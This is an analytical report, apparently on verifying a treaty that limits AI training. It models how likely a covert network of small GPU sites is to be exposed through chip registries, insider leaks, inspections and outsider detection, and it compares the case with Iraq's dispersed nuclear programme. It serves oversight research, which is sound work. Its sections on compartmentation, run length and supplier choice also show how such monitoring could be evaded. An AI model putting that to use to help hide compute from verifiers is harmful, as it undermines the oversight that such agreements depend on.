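With 101 covert sites, the verifier would have 1,091 addresses to check, which would take about 55 years at the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year. Each flag is more likely to be correct when the network is larger, because the number of real sites grows while the number of false alarms stays the same.

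Records of chip purchases could narrow the search. If only 2 per cent of the ordinary rooms contained AI chips, setting the rest aside would reduce the false alarms from 1,000 to 20. But this works only if the covert programme's chips appear in the records. If it smuggled them in, the filter would discard its sites too.

Linking records does not remove the problem either. A supermarket chain may have servers in hundreds of branches, all of the same type, paid for by the same company and delivered by the same freight firm. An investigator could usually clear the chain by asking what the machines do and checking a few of them, but this takes time, and the chain may object to revealing its business to a foreign inspector.

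### Tracking chips from the factory

These difficulties are one reason to follow the chips from the start instead of searching for the buildings that hold them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that following the chips is more reliable, although they would also monitor data centres.

Their case rests partly on how hard sites are to find. They consider a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, and conclude that a state that already had the chips could probably hide it. Around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so such a cluster would not stand out. The amount of computing chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a given amount of computing becomes steadily harder to find through its power use. A 16-chip site is about 300 times smaller than the 5,000-chip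 cluster, so the argument applies to it even more strongly.

A search for data centres would also turn up many that have nothing to do with the agreement. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Some data centres run secret government networks, and states would resist letting inspectors inside. AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors who count chips as they leave the factory can start with a nearly complete list, and would then have to track where the chips go.

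Keeping track of chips could involve regular visits to count them and cameras to confirm that none leave. Future chips might also report their own location. Rahman describes a method in which a chip responds to a coded message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If thousands of chips stopped responding, that alone would be a warning. But existing chips generally lack this feature, and many lack the firmware needed to add it. Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips remain useful, and distributed training can combine old and new chips in one run.

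In the smuggling cases, billions of dollars' worth of servers allegedly left the legitimate supply chain after the manufacturer had sold them, and auditors who went to check were deceived. A registry would therefore need to follow every resale, and its inspectors would need to test machines as well as count them.

Even a good registry would have errors, and their size determines which networks it could reveal. Suppose it covered five million chips and usually could not account for 0.5 per cent of them, or 25,000. The 75,296 chips of the 4,706-site network would be about three times the usual error. The 1,616 chips of the 101-site network would be too few to distinguish from that error, as would the 32 chips that are enough to break the proposed ban.

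## Choosing a leak rate per person

Purchase records may not be enough to single out a network of 101 sites, so a verifier may depend on somebody inside it talking. The chance of a leak depends on how many staff know the secret, how long they have to keep it, and the yearly leak rate per person. Nobody has measured that rate for a secret AI programme, so an analyst has to borrow one from other kinds of secret, where the figures range from about four in a million to more than one in two.

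### The Grimes model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked whether thousands of people could really have hidden a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. The model supposes that N people share a secret, that each has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, and that one exposure is enough to end it. The chance L that the secret comes out within t years is then:

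L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

The term (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year, so one minus that term is the chance that at least one person talks. Grimes treats this chance as the average number of exposures per year and multiplies it by t to get the average over t years. The exponential converts that average into the chance of at least one exposure.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale through its PRISM programme. Peter Buxtun revealed in 1972 that the Public Health Service had left African-American men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis long after penicillin could cure it. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI in 1998.

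| Case | People counted | Years | Person-years | p, per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 245 |

For PRISM, a p of 4.09 per million gives an 11.6 per cent chance of exposure in any one year. Over six years, the expected number of exposures is 0.69 and L is 50 per cent. Grimes assumed that L was 50 per cent in every case when the secret came out.

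The choice between these rates greatly changes the estimate. A 4,706-site network with local crews might have 381 aware staff. The chance that one of them would expose the network in two years is about 0.3 per cent at the PRISM rate and about one in six at the FBI rate.

### A simpler formula for large groups

The expression 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is a probability, so it cannot exceed one. Grimes uses it as the expected number of exposures per year, which limits any conspiracy to one a year, however many people are involved. No group can therefore reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than three years. The limit shows in the published results, where four imagined conspiracies of between 405,000 and 736,000 people all take 3.15 to 3.70 years to reach that level.

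The limit also depends on the unit of time. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same formula with a weekly p, which raised the limit from one exposure a year to one a week. The chance of exposure for a conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company employees then reached 95 per cent in 45 weeks. With a yearly p, it would have taken about 160 weeks.

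Counting person-years avoids the problem. A secret shared by N people for t years has to survive Nt person-years, and the chance that it survives them all is (1 − p)ᴺᵗ. For small p this is very nearly exp(−pNt), so:

L = 1 − exp(−pNt)

The simpler formula gives about 44 weeks for the drug-company conspiracy in either unit. It also gives slightly lower leak rates for the three scandals, at 3.9, 4.1 and 231 per million, and the calculations below use it. The two formulas hardly differ for a few hundred people and a low leak rate. But if each of the 381 aware staff had a one in 200 chance of leaking every year, the original formula would give an 82 per cent chance of exposure in two years, and the simpler one would give 98 per cent.

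A different error led Grimes to publish a correction. For groups that shrink as members die or leave, the original paper multiplied the whole period by the leak rate of the people remaining at the end, so the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time, which is impossible. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. In March, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral that adds up the risk as the group changes. This changed the results for shrinking groups. It did not change the results for groups of constant size, including the three values of p, or the cap of one exposure a year.

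A covert network's workforce would also change as installers finish and technicians arrive. To account for this in the simpler formula, the analyst can replace Nt with the total person-years that aware staff serve.

### How many people knew

Grimes counted everyone who worked for the agency involved, or for the relevant part of it, as a conspirator. The PRISM figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes accepts that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. The figure may not include Snowden, who was a contractor. For Tuskegee, Grimes could not find historical staff numbers and used the size of the modern officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, although one division had run the study.

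Grimes overcounted the conspirators deliberately, because this lowers p and he wanted to show that large conspiracies fail even on assumptions that favour them. But it makes these rates too low for an analyst who counts only the staff who know the secret. If 1,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, the rate would be 116 per million, about 30 times higher.

The FBI case shows how wide the uncertainty is. The 500 people are the modern forensic staff, but the best-documented part of the scandal involved 28 hair analysts, at least 26 of whom gave misleading testimony. Counting only those 28 would raise the rate from 231 to about 4,100 per million. Whitehurst's complaints went well beyond hair analysis, so the right number of people is probably between 28 and 500. The rate also depends on the start date. Grimes starts in 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to superiors about the problems. Starting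 in 1932, when the laboratory was founded, would cut the rate to 21 per million, though Grimes reasonably objects that nobody could have known of the faults for most of that time.

### What one exposure can tell an analyst

We could learn little about p from a single case, even if we had an exact count of the people who knew the secret. Grimes assumes that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, but Snowden may have acted unusually early or late. If the chance of exposure within six years was only 5 per cent, the PRISM rate would be 0.3 per million. If it was 95 per cent, the rate would be 17 per million, nearly sixty times higher.

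In the discussion nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that three cases with a fifty-fold spread cannot support a general value of p. Chris Bauch, the journal's handling editor, replied that three estimates were better than none. Both are right, so it is sensible to use a range of rates. All three cases also come from government agencies in one democracy with a free press, so they are a weak guide to a programme in a closed state.

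Another problem is that all three secrets came out. Grimes concedes that this may make p too high but expects the other cautious assumptions to outweigh it. Research on cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices, shows how the bias could work. In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei point out that a cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because it collapses on its own. If all cartels face the same risks, the discovered ones last as long on average as the rest. Their average duration therefore reflects the rate at which cartels end for either reason, which is higher than the rate of discovery alone.

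The same reasoning applies to government secrets. Suppose one in ten secret programmes is exposed and the rest close quietly. An analyst who studied only how long the exposed ones lasted would overestimate the rate of exposure about tenfold. Nobody knows the true proportion, so the bias from studying only exposed programmes could cancel much of the error from counting whole agencies, or even outweigh it.

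### Price-fixing cartels

Cartels are a useful comparison because economists have studied hundreds of them and have tried to account for those that were never caught. The usual method infers a yearly rate from how long convicted cartels lasted. Harrington and Wei cite estimates of 13 to 17 per cent a year for the United States, about 13 per cent for the European Union and 24 per cent for a group of developing countries. The newest estimate, from *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026), is 18 to 31 per cent for Peru. Harrington and Wei argue that such figures are only an upper limit on the chance of getting caught, though many economists read them as the chance itself. Harrington and Wei estimate a 17 per cent chance each year that a cartel collapses, gets caught or both.

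*A tip of the iceberg* (Ormosi, 2011) estimates the yearly chance that the European Commission would catch a company in a cartel. Ecologists mark captured animals and see how many they catch again, and the paper applies the same method to repeat offenders among 492 companies that the Commission had caught. The chance was below 20 per cent in most years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10 per cent. This too is an upper limit, since companies that the Commission never caught are presumably harder to catch.

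These rates apply to whole cartels or companies, and the studies do not count the people who knew. If a cartel had 30 knowing participants and a 15 per cent yearly chance of discovery, the rate per person would be about 5,000 per million a year. With 100 participants, it would be about 1,500.

Even those figures probably overstate what insiders alone would reveal, because customers also complain about suspicious prices, investigators raid offices, and leniency programmes encourage companies to confess. A covert network has no customers to overcharge, and a state running one would not investigate itself. But cartel members profit from the cartel and share the guilt, which gives them more reason to stay silent than a salaried technician would have.

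### Fraud and misconduct at work

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and 55 per cent of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds, typically after about a year.

That figure is a share of discovered frauds. Converting it into a leak rate would require knowing how many colleagues were aware of each fraud and how many frauds went unnoticed. The comparison also makes leaks to a verifier look more likely than they are, because a defrauded employer wants to hear about the crime, whereas the employer in a covert network is committing the violation.

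Surveys of employees give much higher figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries. In the median country, 72 per cent of those who had seen misconduct reported it. The figure was 62 per cent in the United States, 63 per cent in China and 49 per cent in Japan. A survey by the Institute of Business Ethics found 64 per cent. Gallup found a lower figure, four in ten, although nine in ten employees had said they would report unethical behaviour (Wetherell and Pendell, *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*).

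None of these figures measures how often people leak state secrets. Most of the misconduct was presumably far less dangerous to report than a secret government programme, and the figures include reports to managers. Among people in the ACFE cases who did not use a formal channel, the largest group (32 per cent) told their direct supervisor. In a covert network, the supervisor already knows about the programme, so telling them would not expose it. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his FBI superiors over several years, and the secret was kept because they ignored the letters.

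A rate anywhere near these survey figures would also make large secrets impossible to keep. If only 100 people had known about PRISM and each had a 40 per cent chance of going public every year, about 40 of them would have done so in the first year, yet PRISM stayed secret for about six years.

The surveys could still understate the effect of a grave violation. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) found that saving lives mattered more than punishment or reward to federal employees deciding whether to report wrongdoing. Staff who believed that a forbidden AI model could kill people might be more willing to talk than staff who saw a colleague falsify expenses. But the federal employees were answering a questionnaire, and Gallup's results show that such answers can be far from what people do.

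### A range to use

A range from 10 to 5,000 leaks per million aware people per year covers the more credible readings of this evidence.

| | Leak rate, per million per year | Equivalent yearly chance | Person-years for an even chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 |
| Middle | 250 | 1 in 4,000 | 2,800 |
| High | 5,000 | 1 in 200 | 140 |

The low rate is based on PRISM, assuming that a tenth of the NSA's staff knew about it and that three out of four such secrets never come out. Both proportions are guesses. Using Grimes's lower rate of 4 per million would mean assuming that every NSA employee knew about PRISM, or that nearly all comparable secrets stay hidden.

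The high rate is close to the FBI figure for 28 analysts and to the cartel figure for 30 participants. The agreement is partly luck, since the 30 is also an assumption. The middle rate is close to the FBI figure for 500 staff and is roughly the geometric mean of the extremes. It is a convenient reference point, but there is no particular reason to think it is the most likely value.

These rates come mainly from secrets that became public, so they describe leaks serious enough to expose a programme. Careless remarks to relatives must be much more common. Because the rates already largely account for tips that nobody believes, reducing them much further for that reason would count the same effect twice. Secret weapons programmes, such as Iraq's after 1981, resemble a covert network more closely than fraud or price-fixing does, so an analyst can use them to check whether the range is reasonable.

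### What moves a programme within the range

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of well-known cases. At least 87 per cent acted partly for moral reasons, which suggests that the leak rate would depend heavily on whether staff thought the programme was wrong. Some staff might know that it broke an agreement and still not think it wrong, because they regarded the agreement as unfair or assumed that rival countries were cheating too.

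Fear of retaliation, however, discourages leaks. Beri and Baker found that it was a concern for between 43 and 83 per cent of the whistleblowers; the range is wide because the evidence was unclear in some cases. At least 57 per cent did suffer retaliation. In the median country in ECI's survey, 46 per cent of employees who reported misconduct believed they had suffered for it. These people mostly risked their careers, and the deterrent would be much stronger in a state that imprisons leakers or threatens their families.

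Loyalty is harder to measure. Social pressure discouraged at least 47 per cent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and at least a third had a grudge. A small team that believes in its work may be very discreet, but a pay dispute or dismissal could make one member less discreet without affecting the others. Using a single leak rate for everybody is therefore a simplification.

Money played a part in 27 per cent of the cases, although only four of the 30 people reported through a process that could have paid them. Rewards might have a larger effect where they are offered.

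People also need a safe way to report and some reason to think that reporting will achieve something. In the ACFE study, frauds typically lasted 11 months in organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one. Organisations with such channels probably have better controls in other ways, so the channel may not account for the whole gap. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, 69 per cent of federal employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 did not report it, mainly because they expected nothing to be done. In the IBE survey, 34 per cent of employees who stayed silent gave this reason, and the same share cited fear for their jobs.

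A person's leak rate may also depend on how long they have known the secret. At least two-thirds of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. Their sample excludes people who stayed silent, so it cannot show how many people would ever talk. But if those who talk tend to do so early, staff who have just learned the secret are riskier than those who have kept it for years, and a programme that keeps replacing its staff would leak more than a stable one with the same number of person-years.

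An analyst should choose a rate nearer the high end for a private company in an open society, where employees can change jobs, speak to journalists and go to court. A rate nearer the low end suits a state programme whose staff support its purpose, cannot easily leave the country and know of no outsider they could safely tell.

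## Calculating how the risk of exposure grows with the number of sites

An analyst can combine the headcount, the leak rate and the chance of discovery by outsiders to calculate the chance that somebody exposes a covert network before its training run ends. With a middling leak rate and two people at each site who know about the programme, that chance is about 9 per cent for one site and 95 per cent for 2,880 sites. With the lowest of Grimes's leak rates, it is below 5 per cent in both cases. Because the result depends so heavily on the leak rate, the formula is better for showing which facts an analyst needs than for producing a single answer.

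### Building the formula

If a core team of F aware people works for T years, with a leak rate of p per person-year, the expected number of exposures is pFT. If each of n sites adds s aware people, the number of aware staff becomes F + sn, and the expected number of exposures rises to pT(F + sn). F and s count only aware staff, unlike C and k in the earlier headcount, which covered everybody.

Outsiders can also expose the programme, even if no one inside talks. Let q be the chance that an inspector, a bank, a power company or a neighbour exposes the programme through a given site in a given year. Over n sites and T years, this adds Tqn expected exposures. Finding a site counts towards q only if it gives a verifier credible evidence of the network.

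If exposures are independent of one another, the simpler leak formula then gives the chance P of at least one:

P = 1 − exp(−T(p(F + sn) + qn))

The chance that the programme stays secret is 1 − P, which splits into two factors:

1 − P = exp(−TpF) × exp(−T(ps + q)n)

The factor containing F is the chance that the core keeps the secret, and it does not depend on the number of sites. The factor containing n is the chance that no site exposes the programme. Doubling the number of sites doubles the exponent, which squares this factor. If 625 sites have a 54 per cent chance of all staying secret, 1,250 sites have a 29 per cent chance and 2,500 have about 9 per cent.

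P rises almost in a straight line at first, because each new site adds nearly the same risk as the one before. It flattens as it approaches its maximum of 100 per cent. At a leak rate of 245 per million with two aware people per site, going from 1 site to 101 adds 8.5 percentage points. Going from 2,880 to 2,980 adds only half a point, because somebody would almost certainly have exposed a network that large already.

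### A worked example

Suppose a programme has 200 aware people in its core and runs for two years. The table uses two of Grimes's leak rates, 245 per million from the FBI scandal (close to the middle rate of 250 suggested earlier) and 4.09 per million from PRISM. In the last column, nobody inside talks, and outsiders have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of exposing the programme through each site. All the inputs are illustrative.

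| Sites | FBI rate, 2 aware per site | FBI rate, 0.05 aware per site | PRISM rate, 2 aware per site | Outsiders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 34 | 12% | 9% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 101 | 18% | 10% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 625 | 51% | 11% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 2,880 | 95% | 16% | 4.8% | 99.7% |
| 4,706 | 99% | 19% | 7.6% | over 99.9% |

If every landlord and local technician knew what the machines were for, which is a pessimistic assumption for the programme, there would be two aware people per site. In the earlier headcounts, where only travelling technicians or coordinators knew, there were between 0.006 and 0.02 per site. If one in ten landlords and local technicians worked it out, there would be about 0.22 per site, and the risk of exposure for 2,880 sites would be about one in three.

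Rahman's claim that risk grows in proportion to the number of sites therefore holds only for the expected number of exposures, and only if either outsiders are the main danger or the site staff who know about the programme greatly outnumber its core group. If an average of 0.05 people per site know about it, going from 1 site to 4,706 only doubles the risk.

The choice of formula also affects the result, but less than the choice of inputs. Because of its yearly cap, Grimes's original formula cannot give a risk above 86 per cent over two years. At the FBI rate, with two aware people per site, it would give 45 per cent for 625 sites and 78 per cent for 2,880.

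The P needed to deter a violator depends on what the violator stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory that a rational violator goes ahead only if P is less than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If the gain and the penalty are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the programme in the example reaches it at about 610 sites (at the FBI rate, with two aware people per site). If the violator thinks the model is worth nine times the penalty, the threshold is 90 per cent, and the programme reaches it at about 2,250 sites. A government that expected a decisive advantage from the model might accept almost any risk of exposure.

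### How likely outsiders are to expose a site

Nobody has measured q, and public information is of little help in estimating it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a verifier could not completely rule out hidden facilities even of 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing the larger size would be difficult. The paper also says it is hard for outsiders to estimate how small a facility intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods.

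They also estimate how many chips are missing from public accounts. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and they expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained, enough to equip the 4,706-site network thirteen times. So at present, counting chips would probably not expose even the largest network in the table.

Random inspections are easier to put a number on. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 premises in the United States use enough electricity for a 16-chip site not to stand out. If inspectors visit k of N such premises during the run, and have a chance d of recognising a site when they are at the right address, the chance that all n sites escape is:

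(1 − dk/N)ⁿ

Parshall applies this to the 131 sites that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP might need if memory were no constraint. If inspectors always recognised a site when they visited it, they would need about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, makes about 30,000 inspections a year. With ten times as many sites, inspectors would need only about a tenth as many visits for the same chance.

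In the main formula, 2,650 visits a year among 235,000 premises would give each site a 1.1 per cent yearly chance of discovery. The 0.1 per cent in the worked example corresponds to about 235 visits a year. If a verifier carried out the draft treaty's 20 challenge inspections a year at randomly chosen premises, each site's yearly chance of discovery would be 0.0085 per cent. At that rate, the verifier would have a 2 per cent chance over two years of finding at least one of 131 sites, and a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one of 2,880.

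These figures are optimistic in several ways. They assume that electricity records have already ruled out every smaller building, leaving a pool of 235,000 premises. Parshall tried a very simple test on real meter readings, looking for a lasting rise in monthly electricity use, and it missed 17 to 26 per cent of simulated sites. Allowing for those misses would nearly double the number of visits. If inspectors recognised only half the secret sites they visited, the number would double again, to about 10,000 a year.

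More importantly, Parshall counts finding a site as success, even if nothing there points to a wider network. If only one discovery in ten produced evidence of a network, the same 2,650 visits a year would have about a 26 per cent chance of exposing the 131-site programme, down from 95 per cent. Inspectors would do better if they visited addresses already under suspicion because of tips or purchase records.

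### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from the 625-site case at the FBI rate, with two aware people per site and no risk from outsiders. For this case, P is 51 per cent. Each row changes only one input. The two site counts are Parshall's and Rahman's estimates for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP under the proposed memory limit.

| Input | Low value | P | High value | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
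| Leak rate, per million per year | 10 | 3% | 5,000 | over 99.9% |
| Number of sites | 298 | 32% | 4,706 | 99% |
| Aware staff per site | 0.05 | 11% | 2 | 51% |
| Outsiders' yearly chance per site | 0 | 51% | 0.1% | 86% |
| Length of the programme, in years | 0.5 | 16% | 2 | 51% |
| Aware core staff | 30 | 47% | 1,254 | 71% |

The leak rate has the largest effect but is one of the least certain inputs. It also determines whether the number of sites matters much. At 10 leaks per million, going from 1 site to 4,706 raises the risk of exposure from 0.4 to 17 per cent. At 5,000 per million, the core alone gives the programme an 86 per cent chance of exposure, so more sites can add little. The number of sites makes a large difference only between these extremes, or where outsiders have a reasonable chance of exposing each site.

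At the FBI rate, two aware people at a site carry a combined risk of about one in 2,000 a year. If outsiders are more likely than that to expose the programme through each site, they are a greater danger than the site staff. An analyst might therefore learn more by estimating what power companies, banks and chip suppliers would notice than by refining the leak rate further.

### When the risks rise and fall together

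The formula assumes that each person and each site carries an independent risk of exposure. In a real network, the same verifier looks for all the sites with the same methods, so better methods raise the risk at every site.

Suppose an analyst thinks q is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 per cent. The average is 0.1 per cent, as in the worked example, where 625 sites had a 71 per cent chance of exposure. But the chance is 12 per cent if q is low and 91 per cent if q is high, which averages to 51 per cent. This is below 71 per cent because P levels off as q rises, so good methods raise the risk by less than poor methods lower it. For 2,880 sites, the same uncertainty reduces the risk from 99.7 to 72 per cent. If there were an even chance that the verifier's methods did not work at all, the risk from outsiders could not exceed 50 per cent, however many sites there were.

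The same problem arises with the leak rate. The correct method is to calculate P for each possible rate and then average the results. For 625 sites with two aware people each, and equal weight on rates of 10, 250 and 5,000 leaks per million, this gives a 52 per cent chance of exposure. Averaging the rates first gives about 1,750 leaks per million and a 99 per cent chance, which overstates the risk. With the correct method, the risk from insiders rises from 32 per cent for 1 site to 72 per cent for 4,706. With only 0.05 aware people per site, it rises from 32 to 40 per cent. The equal weights are arbitrary, so these percentages are only illustrative.

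When the leak rate is uncertain, a year without exposure is evidence that the rate is low. Grimes describes the leak process as memoryless, meaning that a secret that has lasted a year is exactly as safe as it was at the start, which is true if the rate is known. In the example with two possible values of q, the 625-site programme has a 38 per cent chance of exposure in its first year. If it survives, the chance for the second year falls to 22 per cent, although nothing about the programme has changed.

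Events can also affect all the staff at once. Scher and colleagues suggest that people involved in a secret violation may fear what a superintelligent AI could do. An alarming result during training might make many of them more willing to talk in the same week, while harsh punishment of one whistleblower could make everyone else less willing. An analyst can account for this by calculating P separately for calm and alarmed staff and taking a weighted average, though the weights would be little more than guesses.

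Shared suppliers are another reason that risk may not grow with the number of sites. Scher proposes sting operations to catch chip owners who are willing to sell or rent to covert projects. Suppose such efforts had a 10 per cent chance each year of exposing the programme through any one supplier. A single supplier would add an 18 per cent risk over two years, whether it equipped 100 sites or all 2,880. If each supplier served only 100 sites, there would be 29 suppliers, and the risk that at least one would expose the programme would be over 99 per cent. But the single supplier would have records of every delivery, so exposure through that supplier would do far more damage.

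A case from British Columbia shows how one method can uncover many unconnected sites. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they did so at about 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much power as a 16-chip site, or at as few as 1,200 if fans and cooling used much of the electricity. The utility, BC Hydro, introduced smart meters and later compared the power entering parts of its grid with the power its customers paid for. Theft fell by more than 80 per cent. Most of the growers had no connection with one another, but their theft could be detected in the same way, so their risks of exposure were not independent.

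A covert network that paid its bills would not have that weakness. However, its sites would probably resemble one another more closely than the growers' did, because they would run the same kind of machine on the same job. A method that reliably detected one of them would probably detect most of the others. Conversely, as Parshall points out for repeated inspections, a site hidden well enough to deceive one visitor is likely to deceive the next.

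### What compartmentation can and cannot do

Compartmentation lowers the risk of exposure by reducing the number of people at each site who know about the violation and could deliberately report it. In the worked example, cutting that number from 2 to 0.05 lowers the risk for 2,880 sites from 95 to 16 per cent. This is likely to help a programme more than any change in the leak rate within a single organisation.

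There are limits to this, because the 200 people in the core need to know what they are building, and at the FBI rate they alone create a 9 per cent risk of exposure over two years. Somebody also has to pay the rents, order the parts and send the software to every site. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) models this problem mathematically, with a leader who hides in a network while an adversary attacks one member. A member with no links is safest, but the rest of the network cannot reach them. Any working design therefore involves trading some security for contact.

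Compartmentation also does little to reduce the risk from outsiders, and may even increase it, because a landlord who does not know about the secret has no reason to keep quiet about the site. In the formula, this moves some of the risk from p to q. If q were 0.1 per cent, a 625-site programme with only 0.05 aware people per site would still have a 74 per cent chance of exposure, compared with 86 per cent with two aware people per site.

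### How one discovery leads to others

P is the chance that at least one site is exposed, so it does not depend on how many more the verifier finds afterwards. The number found later matters for proving the violation and stopping the run.

*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a model of how much of a secret network stays hidden after investigators identify one member. Suppose the network has M members, the identified member has c contacts, and investigators trace each contact with probability r. The share still hidden is:

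(M − 1 − rc)/M

If investigators identified a coordinator with 50 contacts in a network of 101 people and traced half of those contacts, 74 per cent of the network would remain hidden. If they identified a local technician whose only contact was the coordinator, more than 98 per cent would remain hidden. The review also covers a version in which well-connected members are more likely to attract attention, which would make a coordinator easier to find as well as more damaging to lose.

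This calculation stops after one step, but real investigators would go on to question the people they had traced. If each discovery led to an average of 0.5 more, one discovery would produce two in total, including itself. At an average of 0.9, the total would be ten. At an average of one or more, the chain could continue through most of the network. A coordinator with 50 contacts reaches that average if investigators can trace just one in fifty of them.

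A verifier could learn half the addresses in a 2,880-site network from eight of its 16 travelling technicians, but if the network used local crews, the verifier would need about 29 of the 58 coordinators. With local crews, more people would know about the programme, so the chance of some exposure would be higher, but each exposure would usually reveal less. The number of other sites inspectors could trace from a single site would depend largely on whose name, payment or delivery address they found there.

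### Fewer sites for longer, or more sites for less time

A violator who wants to do a given amount of computing can use a few sites for a long time or many sites for a short time. Rahman argues that a long run gives whistleblowing, intelligence work and inspections more time to succeed, but that a short one takes more hardware, and so more sites, more visibility and more money. Rahman concludes that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would probably choose long runs, up to the limit of about two years.

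The risk from the sites depends on nT, the number of site-years. If efficiency stayed the same, 625 sites running for two years and 2,500 running for six months would both do the same computing in 1,250 site-years, so the risk from their sites would be the same. The shorter run would have a small advantage because its core would have to keep the secret for only six months.

That advantage disappears when the calculation includes preparation time. The table below again uses the FBI rate and two aware people per site. Its last row adds three months during which all the sites exist but have not started training.

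| | 625 sites for 2 years | 2,500 sites for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Site-years of training | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Core person-years | 400 | 100 |
| P without preparation | 51% | 47% |
| P with three months' preparation | 55% | 62% |

If a programme opened its sites gradually, the analyst would add up the risk over time, as Grimes does in the corrected version of the leak model for groups that change in size. Opening 2,880 sites evenly over the first of two years, rather than all at the start, would reduce the total from 5,760 site-years to 4,320 and the risk of exposure from 95 per cent to 89 per cent. But the sites that opened late would do less training, so the programme would have to run longer or settle for a weaker model.

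In fact, efficiency falls as a network grows, because a larger network wastes more of its computing. In Rahman's results, 34 sites need two years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. The 101-site network, which can do 2.1 × 10²⁵ in that time, would finish the smaller run in a little under a year, using about 96 site-years compared with 68 for the 34-site network. This comparison is rough, because Rahman chose both networks to minimise cost, but it suggests that using more sites to finish sooner can add about 40 per cent to the site-years. The same comparison between the two largest networks in Rahman's results gives an increase of only about 8 per cent.

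Neither choice removes the risk, because the work still takes a minimum number of site-years and the core has to keep the secret throughout. Doing less computing does reduce the risk. If the 34-site programme in the worked example stopped after six months, its risk from insiders would fall from 12 to 3 per cent. It would have completed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a quarter of its target but still two and a half times the limit in the draft treaty.

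## Iraq after the Osirak strike: a dispersed nuclear programme as a test

Analysts have no exposed AI programme to check these calculations against, but Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s offers a partial test. The programme involved thousands of people at more than twenty sites, and inspectors did not uncover most of it until 1991.

### From one reactor to more than twenty sites

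On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, shortly before Iraq could start it up. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. As a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to accept visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* reports that after the strike Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to lead the programme, persuaded Saddam Hussein to stay in the treaty, because leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions. It also reports that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, advised the Iraqis on dispersing their facilities.

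The new programme concentrated on enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the rare type of uranium atom that a bomb needs. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort the atoms by weight. The United States had used this method in the Second World War but later abandoned it as inefficient. A separate group of Iraqi scientists worked on centrifuges, which separate the atoms by spinning uranium gas at high speed.

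| Site | Main function |
|---|---|
| Tuwaitha | Research on enrichment and plutonium, at a centre that the IAEA visited |
| Tarmiya | First large electromagnetic enrichment plant |
| Ash Sharqat | Duplicate of Tarmiya |
| Al Jesira | Uranium compounds for the enrichment machines |
| Al Atheer | Development and assembly of the bomb |
| Rashdiya | Centrifuge research |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge production (under construction) |

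The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts more than 20 sites that inspectors eventually found, including 16 "main facilities". NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, counts ten major installations and more than 20 factories that made equipment and materials for them. The total depends on how many suppliers an analyst includes.

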